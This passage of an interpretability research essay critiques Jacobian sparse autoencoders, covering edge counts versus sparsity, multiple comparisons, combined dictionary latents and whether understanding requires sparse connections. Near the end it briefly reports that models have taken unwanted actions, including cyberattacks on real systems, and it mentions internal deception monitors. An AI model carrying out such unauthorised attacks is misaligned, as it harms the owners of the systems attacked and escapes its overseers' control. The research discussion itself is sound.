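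Farnik and colleagues ran a similar comparison on the Jacobian and got a clearer result. At layer 15 of Pythia-410m and layer 3 of Pythia-70m, the trained model had substantially fewer Jacobian entries above each threshold than the randomized one, with both ordinary SAEs and JSAEs. The penalty also reduced the count by a larger factor in the trained model. They conclude that language models learn sparse computation.

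But this comparison counts entries above a threshold, so it can't distinguish a sparser Jacobian from one whose entries are all smaller. The published Lp norms could, but they cover only JSAEs on the trained model. Preserving the mean and variance of each weight matrix, as Heap and colleagues did, wouldn't keep the Jacobian the same size. For example, suppose W₁ has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0). If W₂ is the same matrix, the product W₂W₁ has one entry of 1. If W₂ has rows (0, 1) and (0, 0) instead, its entries have the same mean and variance, but the product is zero. The size of a Jacobian depends on how well the layers line up, which changes during training and is lost when the weights are randomized.

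The penalty's larger relative effect on the trained model could still come from a difference in scale between the two models' Jacobians. Suppose the fraction of entries above a threshold t is e^(−t/s), where s is the typical size of an entry. In the random model, let s be 1 for ordinary SAEs and 0.5 for JSAEs. With t = 1, the penalty reduces the fraction from 37% to 14%, or by a factor of 2.7. If the trained model differs only in that every entry is half as large, the penalty reduces the fraction from 14% to 1.8%, or by a factor of 7.4.

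The control therefore shows that training changes the Jacobian in a way that ordinary explanation scores can miss, but not that trained models have fewer dependencies. The post's author agreed that more data on this comparison would be useful and did not consider it a central claim.

Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that interpretability research in general needs such checks. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found regions of the salmon's brain that seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs, because it did not correct for its many comparisons. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing every explanation against explicit alternatives. For the Jacobian, one alternative would be a random network rescaled so that its Jacobian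 has the same overall size as the trained network's.

The multiple-comparisons problem in the salmon study also applies to the example pairs. A JSAE with 65,536 latents on each side has 4.3 billion possible pairs, and the published examples come from the 32 with the largest average Jacobian entries. Ranking a randomized model's pairs the same way would show how many striking examples appear without any learning.

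### Few edges and short descriptions

Counting edges can overstate or understate how hard a function is to understand. The average of 1,000 inputs is easy to understand, but it has 1,000 nonzero derivatives. Each derivative is 0.001, so the L1 norm of the Jacobian row is 1, and an L1 penalty is the same for the average as for a function that copies a single input. With a threshold of 0.01, which Farnik and colleagues use in some of their counts, the average would appear to depend on none of its inputs.

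A single edge can also carry a complicated function. A network with one input, one output and 4,096 ReLU units can compute a function whose slope changes up to 4,096 times. Describing that function could take thousands of numbers, even though its Jacobian has only one entry. This seems rare in the Pythia MLPs, where the linearity tests found that only 2% of the curves were neither straight lines nor jumps. The tests would need repeating for other kinds of layer.

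Some functions use different inputs on different occasions. Suppose a function takes a list of 1,000 numbers and an index s, and returns the number at position s. At any point, its Jacobian has a single nonzero entry, for the number it returns. The entry for s is zero because a change too small to reach the next whole number has no effect. A graph based on the Jacobian at one point therefore leaves out s, even though s determines which number is returned. Over a large dataset, the output depends on all 1,001 inputs, so a graph of all these dependencies makes the function look complicated even though its rule can be stated in one sentence.

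Many connections in a dense set may also serve no purpose and arise only because a language model's features have to share directions. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) calls these interference weights and defines them as connections that link interpretable components but are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. For example, two features that never occur together can have a large weight between them.

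A JSAE's Jacobian omits connections between latents that are never active together, but it still includes interference between latents that are. Turner and colleagues score each weight by how much it affects the output and by whether it helps. A Jacobian penalty depends only on the size of an effect, so it may suppress a weak but useful connection and leave a strong but useless one.

### Computation inside the dictionary

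The number of edges also depends on what the latents represent. Take an MLP that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), and suppose the input SAE has one latent for each of x₁ and x₂. At (1, 1), the output has two edges with slopes of 1, so the L1 norm is 2. If the SAE instead has a single latent for "both", with the decoder direction (1, 1)/√2 and an activation of 1.41, it reconstructs this input perfectly, and the output has one edge with a slope of 1.41.

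The penalty is lower and the graph is smaller, but the MLP still performs the same test on the same two inputs. The explanation has changed from "the output is active when x₁ and x₂ are both present" to "the output is active when the 'both' latent is active". Part of recognizing the combination has moved from the MLP to the SAE's encoder, which the graph does not describe. An encoder can easily recognize the combination because it is a linear map followed by a cutoff.

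Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* argues generally against dictionaries that explain each layer's activations in isolation. It argues that they tend to find features of the activations, which capture the activations' statistical structure but aren't necessarily the features the model uses in its computations.

One of its examples involves coloured shapes. With ten colours and ten shapes, a dictionary could have 20 latents, one for each colour and each shape, with two active at a time, or 100 latents, one for each combination such as "red square", with one active at a time. According to the discussion of *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, training an SAE on one layer cannot show which of the two the model uses. Even if one dictionary is sparser, the model may use the other because it suits later computations.

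A Jacobian penalty uses information about what the MLP does with its input, but it can still favour the wrong dictionary. Suppose the MLP simply passes on colour and shape separately, along perpendicular directions, and the output SAE has separate latents for "red" and "square". If the input SAE also has separate latents, a red square gives two edges with slopes of 1, for an L1 norm of 2. If the input SAE instead has a single latent for "red square", each of the two edges has a slope of 0.71 and the L1 norm is 1.41. If the output SAE also uses a combined latent, there is one edge with a slope of 1. The penalty is then half what it was with separate latents, although the MLP never combines colour with shape.

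The combined input latents also hide edges from the penalty. Over the whole dataset, the "red" output latent depends on ten of them, one for each shape, but only one is active at a time, so the penalty at any token includes at most one of the ten edges. If the dictionary is small, the reconstruction terms in the loss favor separate latents, because 20 separate latents can cover what would otherwise take 100 combined ones. A dictionary of 65,536 latents may have room for many common combinations.

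One reader objected that combined latents don't really misrepresent the model. Adding up the effects of "red square", "red circle" and so on recovers the effect of "red", and knowing which concepts a model represents is valuable even if the latents group them differently. The reply was that the same defence would apply to raw neurons, which also contain all the information, and that the purpose of a decomposition is to work out how the model groups it.

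We could also change a latent and check whether the model's output changes as expected. This can identify a latent that the model ignores. It is less useful for choosing between "red" and "red square", because both affect the output and we may not know what the exact effect should be.

### Whether understanding requires sparse connections

A function with many arguments can have a short description, as the average and the list lookup show. So sparse connections may not be essential for turning a language model into something like readable source code. Farnik and colleagues argue that some method of finding them is essential for this, which could be true even if JSAEs have these faults.

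Recent work suggests this may be common in language models. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied the MLP neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B without training a dictionary. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. They then traced which neurons drive each neuron and which use its output, and grouped these small circuits by function. Most neurons had a single function or one that clearly dominated.

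Given short written descriptions of the neurons, another model predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage or in random text. A neuron doesn't need to have few connections to be described this way. Arora and colleagues found that a circuit with few neurons in Llama can still need about 100 edges per neuron. If those edges carry related information, one description may cover them all.

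In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata goes further and argues that researchers can study most networks directly, without first training a second model to untangle them. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that 90% of the units he examined (the positive or negative side of a neuron) have one main job. He presents his argument as a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included. If he is right, researchers may not need a dictionary that makes the Jacobian sparse if they can describe the neurons better.

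Other researchers have moved away from the goal of a complete explanation. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that Anthropic's team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, by breaking them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. The team now gives more weight to work that could improve AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the Google DeepMind team's similar shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solutions it can test directly.

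Lindsey gives practical reasons for the change. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people may catch fewer problems by reading their output. Models have also taken unwanted actions, including cyberattacks on real systems, and someone has to investigate why.

These reasons weaken the claim that interpretability as a whole depends on sparse connections, though a complete explanation may still need them. A monitor that looks for signs of deception inside a model needs a signal that reliably tracks deception, but it doesn't need a graph of how the model computes that signal. A JSAE is better suited to investigating which factors led to a particular action. A small graph that holds only for the tokens in question could be useful there, provided that deleting its edges changes the model's behaviour as the graph predicts.
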